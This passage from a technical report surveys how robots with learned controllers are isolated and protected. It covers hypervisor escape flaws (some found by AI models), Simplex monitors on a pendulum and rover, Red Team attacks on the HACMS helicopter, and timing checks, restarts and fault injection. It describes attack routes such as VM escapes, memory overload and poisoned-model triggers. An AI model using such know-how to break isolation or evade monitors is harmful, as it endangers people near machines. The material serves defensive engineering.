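An intruder who breaks out of a virtual machine and takes over the hypervisor controls everything on the computer, including the safe domain. Researchers disclosed several flaws in 2026 that make this possible.

One of them, Januscape, is in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* says the flaw was 16 years old when it became public in July and had no known use in attacks. According to Ubuntu's *Januscape Linux vulnerability mitigations available*, a published demonstration lets a virtual machine crash the host computer, and some reports claim that a full takeover is possible. The flaw affects only Intel and AMD processors, and only the feature that runs virtual machines inside other virtual machines, which a robot rarely needs.

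A flaw from June is more relevant to robotics because it affects 64-bit Arm processors, the type in the Raspberry Pi, the Jetson and the rover's chip. The CyberSec Guru's *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)* calls this flaw the first publicly demonstrated escape from KVM on such processors. It was in the code that passes device interrupts to virtual machines. Turning off rarely used functions would not necessarily remove that kind of flaw, since most hypervisors have to deliver interrupts somehow.

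AI systems have found hypervisor flaws too. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that Anthropic's model had found one in a production virtual machine monitor, the program that runs virtual machines. The flaw let a virtual machine write to memory outside its own area. The monitor was written in a language that normally prevents such errors, but code that works directly with hardware has to bypass the language's protections in places. The model could have used the flaw to crash the host, but it did not manage to build a working exploit that took control of it.

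In May, the security firm Calif published an AI audit of the operating system FreeBSD that found 15 kernel bugs, including one that allowed an escape from its hypervisor. Cyera's *Escaping the Guest* reports that the company's specially trained language models independently found a flaw in the code that imitates a graphics card in VirtualBox, a hypervisor for desktop computers. Cyera's demonstration crashed the hypervisor.

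These hypervisors serve data centres and desktops, and they contain many functions that a robot does not need. For example, a hypervisor that assigns real devices to fixed domains does not need an emulated graphics card. Leaving out such functions gives attackers less code to exploit, but the lack of published escapes from a simpler hypervisor does not prove that it has no flaws, since far fewer people have examined it.

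A security fix protects a machine only if it is installed there. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares products that isolate programs written by AI. One of them, arrakis, had used the same version of its hypervisor for 471 days while the hypervisor's developers released 12 newer ones. It therefore lacked their May 2026 fix for an escape flaw.

Robots are also harder to patch, because a new hypervisor version changes the trusted computing base and can change how long the monitor takes to run. Engineers may have to repeat their timing measurements before installing it, and the flaw stays open in the meantime. A small separate processor that checks every command and alone controls the motors would still work after an escape. That is a good reason to accept the extra weight and cost in machines that can seriously injure people.

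## What have tests of the combined design shown?

Most of the experiments described so far tested only one half of the design. Jäger and colleagues tested switching rules on a robot that was not under attack, and Bechtel and Yun measured how one program slows another on a computer that wasn't controlling a machine. Nesti and colleagues combined both halves in one system twice, first to balance a pendulum and then to drive the rover. The final version of their study appeared in a journal in 2026.

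### The pendulum

The pendulum is a pole hinged to the end of a horizontal arm. A motor turns the arm and the pole swings freely, so the controller has to keep the pole upright by moving the hinge beneath it. A conventional controller can do this, and Nesti and colleagues say the task does not require a neural network. They chose the task because the pole falls quickly, which leaves two compartments little time to exchange data.

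The network receives four numbers: the angles of the arm and the pole, and how fast each angle is changing. It has one layer of 128 artificial neurons and one output, which sets the motor voltage, for a total of 769 adjustable parameters, compared with about 10,700 on the rover. An evolutionary algorithm trained it in simulation over 250 generations of 50 candidate networks, half of which survived each round. Random pushes during training prepared the network for small disturbances.

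Linux and the network ran on three of the computer's four main cores. The safe domain had the fourth core, 256 megabytes of memory and a small real-time operating system. The safety monitor had the highest priority of the domain's tasks and ran every 2 milliseconds. Every 4 milliseconds, a control task read the sensors, passed the state to the network, computed the safe controller's command, and sent the motor whichever command the monitor had selected.

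The monitor uses the ellipsoid method explained earlier and calculates an instability index, $x^T P x$, from the pendulum's state. The safe controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and hands back control when it falls below 0.1. The monitor also checks that fresh commands are arriving from Linux. To test the ellipsoid, Nesti and colleagues sampled its boundary in simulation while varying the model's parameters by 5%. They found no point from which the safe controller failed, but they note that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

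In the main test, researchers gave the pendulum a strong push. The network's commands brought the pendulum close to instability, so the monitor switched to the safe controller. The network resumed control once the pole was nearly upright again.

They also timed 10,000 rounds. Computing the index took at most 0.4 microseconds, and the slowest times for the measured steps in the safe domain add up to less than 13 microseconds. The trip from the safe domain through Linux and back, including the network's calculation, took between 289 and 3,976 microseconds. The network needs only 640 multiplications, so nearly all of that variation must come from Linux and the neural network software. The slowest trip ended 24 microseconds before the end of the 4-millisecond period, and a longer test might well have included a late command. A late command would not by itself topple the pole, because the monitor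 can switch to the safe controller, but it would interrupt the network's control.

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the pendulum's monitor checks only the present state and omits the one-step prediction that the Simplex guarantee requires. They left it out because time and computing resources were limited and because the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set. They report that in extensive experiments no command moved the pendulum to a state from which it could not recover.

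However, a push is a mild test of this omission. After a push, the network still acts to balance the pole, whereas malware could apply full voltage in the worst direction just as the index approaches 1. Safety would then depend on the distance between the ellipsoid and the true edge of the recoverable set, which nobody has measured. Shrinking the ellipsoid, as described earlier, would restore the guarantee without a prediction.

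### The rover

On the rover, three zones replace the ellipsoid. The monitor determines the current zone from the lidar distances ahead and to the sides:

| Zone | What happens to the network's command |
|---|---|
| Outside all zones | It goes to the motors unchanged |
| Outer zone | The safe controller limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second |
| Middle zone | The safe controller limits the speed to 1 metre per second |
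| Inner zone | The safe controller stops the rover, and a person must confirm before the network can drive again |

Nesti and colleagues tested the zones ahead of the rover by replacing the network's output with a constant command near the top speed of 3 metres per second and pointing the rover at an obstacle. The limits slowed the rover in steps, and it stopped before hitting the obstacle.

The side zones are smaller because the corridor is only about two metres wide, and larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops. Nesti and colleagues consider the smaller zones sufficient because the network's last layer cannot produce a speed above 1 metre per second. But that layer runs in the rich domain, where malware could remove the limit, so the protection at the sides relies partly on a component that the design treats as untrustworthy.

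Because the network never commands more than 1 metre per second, a cap of 1 or 1.5 metres per second has no effect on it, and an ordinary run hardly tests the zones. In the sample run, the rover reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop. Nesti and colleagues therefore created two dangerous situations.

In one test, researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The monitor sent a stop command within one 100-millisecond lidar period. The rover takes longer than that to come to rest, so it would still hit a box that landed within its braking distance, however fast the monitor reacted. The Simplex argument does not cover this case, because the box makes a recoverable state unrecoverable without any command from the controller.

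In the other test, they simulated an attack through the rich domain's internet connection. The rover's software multiplied the network's output by a number that an outside user could send, and they set it to 2. The network could now command up to 2 metres per second. The rover still completed the course without a safety stop, but the zones limited its speed in both bends. On the straight it weaved and came close enough to the walls to enter the outer zone and, briefly, the middle one. Nesti and colleagues think this happened because the network had never driven so fast in training.

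This run shows that the monitor can limit a dangerous command without information about its cause. But the network was still steering to avoid the walls, whereas an intruder could steer towards them. Nesti and colleagues concede that their attack "might not be a proper cyber-attack". Full speed towards a side wall would have been a harder test, because the side zones are the ones whose design assumes a slow network.

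The 2026 version adds that the researchers recorded no false alarms or missed obstacles. The monitor would miss an obstacle only if it received too long a distance, which they think would normally require a faulty or deceived sensor. They recommend a separate check on the sensors but did not build one.

The rover had far more time to spare than the pendulum. In more than 99% of 10,000 trials, a 64-byte message travelled from one domain to the other and back in 10 microseconds or less. The safe domain's program consistently met its 100-millisecond deadline in 3,000 measured rounds, including the time it spent waiting for the network's answer.

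### What the pendulum and rover tests leave out

The researchers simulated the attack by changing a number through a channel they had built for this purpose. They did not try to break out of the rich domain, change the safe domain's memory or take over the hypervisor, CLARE. They also do not report timing measurements taken while a hostile program overloads the shared memory, an attack that slowed some programs more than a hundredfold on other boards. The experiments therefore show that the monitor handles certain bad commands as long as CLARE keeps the domains apart, but not how well CLARE keeps them apart under attack.

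Three of the seven researchers also disclose in the paper that they have financial ties to Accelerat, the company that makes CLARE. These ties are no reason to doubt their measurements, but they make a test attack by outsiders more valuable.

Both networks were small enough to run on ordinary processor cores. A network that recognises obstacles in camera images usually needs a GPU or another accelerator, and these add the variable delays and extra memory traffic described earlier. Nesti and colleagues leave larger, accelerated networks to future work. They also describe individual runs without giving a failure rate, so the tests show only that the design can work.

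The separation had drawbacks even at this scale. The pendulum's safe domain needed one core, but the rover's needed two of the four because that domain ran Linux and the robotics package ROS 2. Dividing the rover's network and USB ports between the domains also complicated design and debugging.

### The Little Bird helicopter

HACMS, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, tested a boundary much more severely. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, describes how they rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter almost ten metres long that can fly with or without a pilot. The Little Bird has a flight computer, which reads the sensors and moves the controls, and a mission computer, which exchanges messages with the ground station and manages a camera.

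DARPA hired a Red Team of professional penetration testers to attack both aircraft. They compromised the helicopter's original software within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory errors in third-party components. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that they could then have crashed the helicopter or flown it anywhere they chose.

Boeing's engineers moved the mission computer's software to seL4 in steps. They first put the old Linux system, unchanged, into a virtual machine. Klein and colleagues stress that this step alone adds no security, because all the software is still in one compartment. The engineers then split the software into several compartments with narrow channels between them, and rewrote the critical parts as small programs that run on seL4 without Linux. The camera software, which everyone expected to have flaws, stayed in a Linux virtual machine.

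The Red Team received much more help than a real attacker would. Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that they had the source code and documentation and took part in design meetings. They tested the aircraft at the start and again after each of three 18-month phases. *HACMS*, a case study on DARPA's website, says they had six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter and failed. They then received root access (full administrator rights) to the camera's virtual machine and could run any code there, which simulated an intruder who had already taken over the rich domain.

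In February 2017 they attacked the helicopter during a flight, with a safety pilot on board who never had to touch the controls. Cofer and colleagues describe two attacks from the flight tests:

- An infected device in a USB socket meant for data recording carried a virus. It tried to spread from the recording software to the rest of the mission computer and disable the camera.
- Tampered camera software tried to change the helicopter's route so that it would leave its permitted airspace.

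Both attacks failed on the rebuilt helicopter. The attackers controlled the compartments they started in but could not escape them or disturb the flight. The Red Team found no exploitable flaw in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft.

Isolation alone would not have stopped the attack on the route, because the false data came through a permitted channel. In one flight mode the helicopter circles whatever point the camera is aimed at, so the camera software legitimately influences where it flies. A geo-fence, a simple form of runtime assurance, kept the helicopter in its airspace. This small program used the helicopter's position and speed to check whether it was about to leave a permitted rectangle, and if so, ordered it to circle inside.

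Apart from the geo-fence, HACMS tested isolation but not ways to control an untrusted pilot. The helicopter had a conventional autopilot with no learned controller. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised operator may give any order, even one that destroys the aircraft, so the main check on a command was whether it came from an authorised sender. If a neural network were an authorised sender, its mistaken commands would pass this check.

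*The HACMS program*, a 2017 article, explains that the programme assumed attackers knew everything about the system but had no physical access to it, and that the hardware was correct. Attacks on memory chips were therefore outside its scope. The infected USB device went somewhat beyond these assumptions. Cofer and colleagues add that no software can prevent radio jamming, and that the helicopter's flight computer kept a commercial operating system that had not been proved correct. They accepted this because the mission computer shielded the flight computer from the outside world.

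DARPA says that nobody has broken into the system since, including hackers who attacked the quadcopter at the DEF CON conference. The Red Team was more cautious in its final report, calling the aircraft resilient against "most forms of attack". Even so, six weeks of work by experts with the source code is much stronger evidence that a boundary works than the rover's simulated attack.

### The container-based drone

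Chen and colleagues tested their drone indoors, where it hovered at a fixed point with the help of a motion-capture system. They attacked it in three ways, by overloading the memory, flooding the safety controller with packets and shutting down the main controller. The drone crashed only when they overloaded the memory with no traffic limit in place.

This drone had no neural network either. One copy of the open-source autopilot PX4 ran inside the container as the complex controller, and another ran outside it as the safety controller. This is enough to test a takeover after an attack, but a programming error in PX4 could affect both copies. Chen and colleagues excluded software bugs and escapes from the container from their study.

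The three attacks tested different parts of the design. During the memory attack, the hostile program was the only one in the container, so the safety controller must already have been flying the drone. That experiment tested whether the safety controller could finish its work on time, and involved no switch between controllers. The attack that shut down the main controller tested the switch to the safety controller after commands stopped arriving.

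The packet flood test used a different switching rule, under which the safety controller takes over when the errors in the drone's tilt or heading become too large. This rule reacts to a dangerous state and does not calculate whether the drone can still recover. The drone was already flying in widening circles when the safety controller took over. It recovered in the laboratory, but beside a wall the same delay might have caused a crash. A monitor based on a recoverable set would have to switch earlier.

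### The studies compared

| Study | Controller | Attack or disturbance | Boundary tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, Nesti and colleagues | Neural network with 769 parameters | A strong push | None, since nobody attacked CLARE | The safe controller restored balance, and the slowest response took 3,976 of 4,000 microseconds |
| Rover, Nesti and colleagues | Neural network with about 10,700 parameters | A thrown box, and doubled network output | None, since nobody attacked CLARE | The monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds for the box and limited the speed in the other run |
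| Little Bird, Cofer and colleagues | Conventional autopilot | Root access to the camera's compartment, a USB virus and tampered camera software | seL4 and the channels between compartments | The attackers did not get out of their compartments or disturb the flight |
| Drone, Chen and colleagues | Conventional autopilot | Memory overload, a packet flood and a controller shutdown | A Linux container's limits on processor time, memory traffic and messages | The drone crashed without a limit on memory traffic and recovered in the other tests |

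### Larger software behind the boundary

More recent work has put larger control software behind a similar boundary. Collins Aerospace (2025) reports that its RapidEdge software, which coordinates several drones, ran unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4. It completed a surveillance mission in a hardware-in-the-loop simulation, which connects real computer hardware to simulated aircraft. This is useful for manufacturers, who could isolate existing software without rewriting it. The mission tested whether the software was compatible with the virtual machine, and a separate test is needed to measure resistance to an intruder.

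None of the four studies in the table gave skilled attackers access to a machine steered by a neural network. Their results also can't simply be combined, because the Red Team's failure to escape from a compartment on seL4 is little evidence that CLARE, or the Linux system and ROS 2 software in the rover's safe domain, would resist attack. A direct test would give a Red Team root access to the rover's rich domain, run a large network on an accelerator there, and challenge the attackers to drive the rover into a side wall. They could try to slow the monitor through shared memory as well as send it bad commands, a combination that an intruder could use but that none of the four studies tested.

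## How is an infected controller detected and restored?

A safety monitor can keep a machine out of danger without removing the malware causing the dangerous commands. The malware can then interfere again each time the learned controller regains control, or send acceptable commands for months until there is a better opportunity to attack.

Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues (2024), in *Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning*, consider malware most dangerous when an intruder uses it to take over one controller after another without disturbing any of them, and later makes them all act at once. Spare controllers are little help if they share the flaw that let the intruder in. A captured controller gives no fault signal, because it keeps running the machine.

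Li, Wang and Zhang point out in *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems* that ordinary software usually crashes the program when it detects an attack, which a moving machine cannot tolerate. A machine with a safe controller can instead switch to it on mere suspicion, since a false alarm causes only an interruption.

### S3A: running time as a sign of infection

S3A, the Simplex design that Mohan and colleagues built with Stuxnet in mind, checks the controller's running time as well as the machine's physical state. Control programs are usually simple and repeat the same steps, so any extra code makes them run longer.

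The test machine was a pendulum on a motorised cart. Its main controller ran 50 times a second on an ordinary Linux computer. An FPGA held the safety monitor, the safe controller and the connection to the sensors and motor, so every command had to pass through the FPGA.

The main controller sent the FPGA a short message at the start and end of each calculation. Between calculations, the computer ran an idle task, a loop that only sent regular messages. Without the idle task, malware could have let the controller run normally and then used the free time unnoticed. The FPGA held a timing model with the shortest and longest permitted times for the calculation, each pass of the idle loop and the whole period. If a message came too early, too late or out of order, the FPGA switched to the safe controller.

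Mohan and colleagues found the normal running time by measurement. In a series of 100,000 runs, the first few took about 17,000 processor cycles because the cache did not yet hold the program's data. Most of the others took between 13,070 and 14,660 cycles. On a 2.67-gigahertz processor, the width of this band is

$$\frac{14{,}660 - 13{,}070}{2.67 \times 10^9 \text{ per second}} \approx 0.6 \text{ microseconds}$$

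The FPGA accepted calculation times of 4.6 to 5.7 microseconds, a range that allowed for delays on the connection. If the controller had not finished after 5.7 microseconds, the safe controller took over. For comparison, the researchers tested detection based only on the pendulum's state. When they applied full motor voltage in the worst direction, detection took five control rounds, or 100 milliseconds.

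Mohan and colleagues say that S3A catches any change of 0.6 microseconds, but their limits are slightly looser. A calculation that normally takes 4.8 microseconds could take 0.9 microseconds longer and still pass. That is about 2,400 extra cycles, which is enough time to make a small change to a command but not to do much else.

The researchers simulated malware by inserting loops of 1, 10 or 100 rounds of arithmetic into the controller. Even the shortest loop pushed the running time out of the accepted band. They disabled interrupts, the signals that make the processor pause its work to serve a device, while the controller ran. They also switched off a neighbouring core so that it could not disturb the cache. A robot's main computer can rarely run under these conditions because it has to serve cameras and a network.

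Malware could also imitate the expected timing, for example by replacing the controller with shorter code and sending the messages at the right moments. Its commands would still go through the FPGA, where the monitor would block any that endangered the pendulum. The timing check therefore provides an early warning, but safety still depends on the physical check.

### Timing checks on neural networks

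Simple neural networks suit this method in one respect, because they perform the same multiplications for every input and their running time should therefore hardly vary. On Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, however, the surrounding software made response times vary by almost 3.7 milliseconds. A timing check would have to accept that whole range, which is about 6,000 times as wide as S3A's band and would give malware time to do a great deal.

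Designers could narrow the range by running the network on a processor without a general-purpose operating system. Mohan and colleagues suggest that a program with many branches could send the FPGA a message at each branch, so that the FPGA can use the expected time for the chosen path. A network could similarly send a message after each layer. S3A's experiments did not include a neural network, so it is unclear how well either measure would work on a robot.

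Timing also can't show whether the weights have been altered. Altered weights don't change which operations the network performs or their order, so it takes practically the same time to produce a harmful command as a safe one.

### Other signs of infection

Other checks look at what a program does instead of how long it takes:

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Control flow, the order in which a program's instructions run | Injected code, or existing code that runs in an abnormal order | Changes to data only, such as a network's weights |
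| Memory use | New programs, or unusual access to memory | Malware that reuses memory the controller already has |
| System calls, a program's requests to the operating system | A controller that suddenly opens files or network connections | Malware in the kernel, which can falsify the record |
| Inspection from outside the virtual machine | Changes to the kernel, the controller's code or its weights | Malware that changes only short-lived data or hides between inspections |

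The check's location matters as much as what it measures. A program inside Linux can watch system calls in detail, but an intruder who controls the kernel can switch it off. A hypervisor can read the rich domain's memory without relying on the kernel, but it gets only raw bytes and has to work out which bytes belong to which program.

Weights normally stay the same during operation, which makes them well suited to inspection from outside. The safe domain or the hypervisor can compute a checksum of the weights and compare it with a stored value. This would be quick for the rover's network, which would take up about 43 kilobytes in the usual 32-bit format. A model with 7 billion 8-bit weights takes up 7 gigabytes, and reading all of it would use memory bandwidth that the safety monitor may need. The checksum would reveal flipped bits or a swapped model. Like a signature, it would miss a hidden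 trigger from training, as well as malware that ignores the network's output without changing the network.

### Restarting from a clean image

Since every detector can miss something, some designs restart the computer regularly, whether or not an infection has been detected. In *Software Rejuvenation for Safe Operation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Romagnoli, Krogh and colleagues use "software rejuvenation" to mean periodically restoring a system from a saved image, which is a complete copy of its software and data. Regular restoration can also be combined with detection. *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection* (2024) reports that its strategy of switching between controllers still works when the detector misses an attack.

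For a restart to remove malware, the malware must be unable to change the image or prevent the restart. The machine must also stay safe while its computer is off. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, present a design that meets these requirements with one main computer and a small external timer. It repeats the following cycle:

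1. The computer starts and loads its software from read-only memory. Its network and debugging connections stay off, so no intruder can reach it.
2. The safe controller runs the machine while another program calculates how long the computer can safely operate before the next restart.
3. The computer sends this time to the timer, a separate microcontroller. The timer accepts one setting per cycle and ignores any others.
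4. The computer turns on its connections, and the main controller takes over.
5. When the time is up, the timer restarts the computer through its hardware reset pin, which no software can block.

If the machine is so close to danger that no restart time is safe, the safe controller keeps control and first moves the machine to a safer state.

### How soon the next restart has to come

The calculation in step 2 assumes that an intruder takes full control as soon as the connections are on. Let $\delta$ be the time until the next restart and $T_r$ the time the restart takes. Abdi and colleagues require that no sequence of commands can bring the machine into an unsafe state within $\delta + T_r$. The safe controller must also be able to return the machine to the recoverable set from every state it could have reached by then, without passing through an unsafe state. The period includes the restart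 because the motors keep carrying out the last command while the computer is off.

Take the robot from the earlier braking calculation, which has a top speed of 3 metres per second and needs 2.1 metres to stop. An intruder could drive it at full speed towards the nearest obstacle, so the gap $g$ has to satisfy

$$g \ge 3\,(\delta + T_r) + 2.1$$

in metres and seconds. With 8.1 metres of free space and a restart of 0.4 seconds, $\delta$ can be at most 1.6 seconds. If the safe phase after each restart lasts 0.1 seconds, the main controller is in charge for 1.6 of every 2.1 seconds, or 76% of the time. A computer that takes 30 seconds to restart would need more than 92 metres of free space.

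Abdi and colleagues applied the method to a fast-moving laboratory helicopter and a slow-warming simulated warehouse. The helicopter had two rotors and was mounted on a stand. Its computer restarted in 390 milliseconds, and the longest safe time between restarts was 1.23 seconds. On average, the main controller was available 64.3% of the time. The warehouse had to stay between 20 and 30 °C. Because its temperature changed slowly, the computer could run for up to 6,235 seconds (about an hour and three quarters) between restarts. With an assumed restart time of 10 seconds, the main controller was available 99.9% of the time.

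The researchers then tested the real helicopter with simulated attacks that shut down the controller, falsified the sensor readings inside the computer, or turned off the rotors as soon as the connections came on. The helicopter never hit the surface below it, but in the last test it made no progress along its course because the safe controller spent each cycle recovering from the previous attack.

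A machine with two compartments can avoid much of this timing problem. On a machine like the rover, a hypervisor could restart the rich domain while the safe controller keeps the machine under control. The restart would interrupt the work but not use up the safety margin, so a delivery robot could stand still for the minute that a large model may need to load. The restart timer and the clean image would have to be outside the rich domain. If malware had reached the hypervisor, the whole computer would have to restart, and the full timing condition would apply again.

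### YOLO: very frequent resets

*YOLO* ("You Only Live Once"; Arroyo, Ibn Ziad and colleagues, 2019) is simpler. It resets the computer at short, fixed intervals and relies on the machine's inertia, rather than a safe controller, to carry the machine through each reset.

Researchers tested repeated resets on a motorcycle engine running at 4,500 revolutions per minute with no load. The controller started in about 20 milliseconds and then needed another 39 to work out the engine's position from its rotation. They could reset it every 125 milliseconds without violating their safety requirements.

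A quadcopter was harder to reset because its flight controller normally took 1.5 seconds to restart, and the quadcopter often crashed as a result. Arroyo and colleagues saved a copy of the controller's memory just after start-up and reloaded it at each reset, which took 3 milliseconds. With a reset every second, the quadcopter flew about as steadily as without resets, but at shorter intervals it began to oscillate. Twenty students who watched videos of the flights noticed the oscillation at intervals somewhere between half a second and a second.

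Frequent resets also leave malware little time to copy itself into permanent storage. *FIRED* (2017), an earlier version of the design, reports that erasing the smallest section of these controllers' flash memory takes about 210 milliseconds and rewriting it takes about 460. Malware could not finish this within the engine's 125-millisecond reset interval, but it could within the quadcopter's one-second interval. The quadcopter therefore also depends on the hardware lock that protects its saved copy.

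These experiments measured how well the machines tolerate resets and did not include live attacks. Arroyo and colleagues allow either software or a cheap external clock to trigger the resets, but malware that controls the software could turn off a software trigger. For machines that cannot go without control even briefly, the researchers suggest using several computers that reset in turn. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) notes that alternating between two controllers is worth the extra hardware only if a restart takes relatively long. Large neural networks may well restart that slowly, because their weights take time to load.

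### What a restart does not repair

Restarting from a clean image does not remove flaws in the manufacturer's software. If the model contains a hidden trigger, every restart reloads it with the rest of the weights. A restart also reloads a faulty update that has become part of the image. An open entry point, such as a default password or a programming error in the Wi-Fi set-up, survives the restart too, and the intruder can come back through it.

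Suppose an intruder has a chance of one in a thousand of damaging a machine in each one-second interval between restarts, and that each attempt is independent of the last. Over an hour of 3,600 intervals, the chance of damage is

$$1 - 0.999^{3600} \approx 97\%$$

Restarts help most against attacks that take longer than the interval between restarts. Abdi and colleagues show that restarts can make matters worse if an attack is most likely to succeed shortly after the computer starts, because each restart gives the intruder another chance.

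A lasting repair requires someone to find the cause and retrain the model, correct the update or close the entry point. Read-only storage makes this slower, since it keeps out the manufacturer's remote fixes as well as malware. Restoring an older version is quicker but may bring back flaws that later versions fixed.

### Changing the software between attacks

Until a repair is available, designers can make an attack harder to repeat. Mertoguno and colleagues divide an exploit into two stages. The intruder first uses a flaw to disrupt a program's normal execution, then tries to take control of the program. The second stage often depends on knowing where the program's code and data are stored. If they aren't where the intruder expects, the program usually crashes before the intruder can control it.

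Software diversity creates such differences on purpose. For the engine, Arroyo and colleagues loaded two versions of the program and switched randomly between them at every function call. The program took 2.13 times as long to run, but the controller had time to spare. They also cite an attack that took at least 29 seconds to guess a program's memory layout on a desktop processor. They estimate that it would take more than four minutes on a typical microcontroller, so frequent resets would interrupt it long before it succeeded. This estimate considers only processor speed, and attackers can exploit some flaws immediately, without guessing.

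Producing many different versions of a program used to take a lot of work. *PatchyBFT* (2026) uses language models to diversify fault-tolerant systems automatically. This could reduce that work, although versions written by the same model may share its mistakes.

### A backup that receives its inputs late

*A physics-based strategy for cyber resilience of CPS* (Mertoguno, Craven and colleagues, 2019) describes BFT++, a design that runs several controllers with different versions of the software alongside a delayed backup. The controllers receive each input immediately, and the backup receives it from a queue a few control rounds later. An input containing an exploit that works on one version should crash another, and the crash serves as the alarm. The system then deletes the harmful input from the queue before the backup processes it, and restores the other controllers from the backup.

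According to Al Maruf and colleagues, a controller takes at most two control rounds to crash, and restoring the system takes at most two more. The queue therefore has to hold back inputs for more than two rounds, and the machine has to tolerate four rounds of wrong commands. The rover's control period is 100 milliseconds, so four rounds last 0.4 seconds, during which it travels 1.2 metres at top speed. With a 4-millisecond period, four rounds would last only 16 milliseconds.

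This works only if the attack makes something crash. A correctly formatted order from a stolen account, an adversarial image, or the trigger word of a poisoned model does not cause a crash, so the backup processes the same input a moment later. Using different software versions does not help if they all run the same weights, because every copy of the network then gives the same wrong command. Designers would need separately trained networks, and even these may share a hidden trigger if their training data came from the same poisoned source.

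## How are malfunctions contained when no attacker is involved?

A learned controller can also fail without an attacker. A memory chip wears out, a program hangs, or the neural network misjudges a scene unlike any in its training data. The safety monitor usually cannot tell which of these has happened, but it can recognise the form in which the malfunction reaches the safe domain. Each form needs its own check:

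| What reaches the safe domain | Example on the rover | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No output | Linux crashes | Heartbeat, a message that arrives at fixed intervals as long as the program is working |
| Late output | The network needs 300 milliseconds instead of 100 | Deadline, after which the safe controller takes over |
| An impossible value | A speed of 40 metres per second | Range check |
| A plausible but wrong value | The distance ahead stays at 3 metres while the rover approaches a wall | Physical prediction, which compares the value with what the rover's movement should produce |
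| A wrong picture of the surroundings | The network overlooks a box | Independent perception, a second way of detecting obstacles |

### Missing and late outputs

A heartbeat is useful only if the controller sends it after finishing a calculation. If a separate routine sends it, the heartbeats can continue after the controller has frozen.

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, that even a correct command needs a deadline, because the surroundings keep changing during the computation. But a command can arrive on time and still rest on old data. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran driving software on small Nvidia computers connected to a simulated road. The cameras delivered 10 images a second and the software sent 100 commands a second. The car completed 97% of its overtaking manoeuvres when the simulator lost or badly delayed 1% of the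 images, but 55% when it lost or delayed 10%. Its success rate at following another vehicle fell much less, from nearly 100% to 94%. A deadline for commands would probably not have caught these failures, because commands can keep coming while images are missing. The age check described earlier would help, because it traces each command back to the measurement behind it.

### Impossible and implausible values

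Range checks catch some hardware faults but miss others. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes simulated faults in the logic gates of a GPU. Some faults turned a result into infinity or "not a number", which a range check rejects. Others turned it into zero, which a range check would accept because zero is a normal turning rate. Most of the bit-flip errors changed more than one bit, so a test that flips one bit at a time leaves out many of the errors real hardware can produce.

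The monitor can use physics to check values within the normal range. If the rover drives towards a wall at 1.5 metres per second, the distance ahead should shrink by 15 centimetres in each 100-millisecond period. A reading that stays at 3 metres is a possible distance but doesn't fit the rover's movement. The difference between the predicted and the measured value is called the residual, here 15 centimetres.

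A residual does not identify its cause. The lidar may have frozen, the wheels may be slipping, or what looks like a wall may be a trolley that somebody is pushing away at the rover's speed. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) therefore recommends looking at how long a residual lasts as well as how large it is. A rover can slow down while the cause is unclear.

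Sometimes the fault is in the machine's body, and the computer's data are all correct. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) reports that extra friction in a robot's joints substantially lowered the models' success rates, even though the robot could still physically do the task. The commands look normal in such cases, so detecting the fault requires comparing them with the resulting movement. The paper's method estimates the fault from recent joint movements and adjusts the commands to compensate.

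### How a bit error travels through a neural network

As with the flipped weights described earlier, the effect of an error in a calculation depends on which bit is wrong. On the robot chip that Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CREATE*, designed, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs in a 24-bit whole number. Suppose the correct total is 900:

- Flipping the lowest bit gives 901, and the difference usually disappears when the chip rounds the total to 8 bits.
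- Flipping the second-highest bit gives 4,195,204, which can swamp every other value in the layer.
- Flipping the highest bit, which marks negative numbers, gives −8,387,708. Many networks replace negative values with zero after each layer, so the next layer receives 0, a far smaller error than four million.

*Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (2021) found that the first two layers of a drone's network masked many errors by setting negative values to zero and passing on only the largest of several neighbouring values. The last layer was the most sensitive to errors because it sets the drone's action directly. Errors in the image filters' weights did more damage than errors in single values because the network applies each filter across the whole image.

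An error that survives the network causes harm only if it also affects the machine. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues tested two complete driving systems in simulation, one from Nvidia and one from Baidu. They injected 5,000 random faults over several weeks, and none created a hazard. Of the single-bit faults, 1.93% changed a driving command, and the vehicle recovered every time. In 7.35% of the injections the software crashed or froze, which a heartbeat monitor would catch.

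Jha and colleagues found no hazards in 5,000 trials and give three reasons. The software recalculates everything 60 to 100 times a second, so a passing error rarely lasts long enough to matter; filters smooth out sudden changes; and at most moments a vehicle has room for a small mistake. Still, this result is statistically compatible with a true hazard rate of up to about 0.06% per fault.

They then searched for the moments when a fault would be most dangerous. They listed 98,400 faults in which the output of one software module jumps to its minimum or maximum. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days, so they used a statistical model of the vehicle to select 561 in less than four hours, and 460 of these caused a hazard. In one case, another car cut in on a motorway and reduced the safety margin from 20 metres to 2, and the fault then raised the throttle setting from 0.2 to 0.6. These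 faults were much cruder than a flipped bit, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. But all 460 hazards occurred in 68 of 7,200 scenes, so the timing of a fault matters a great deal.

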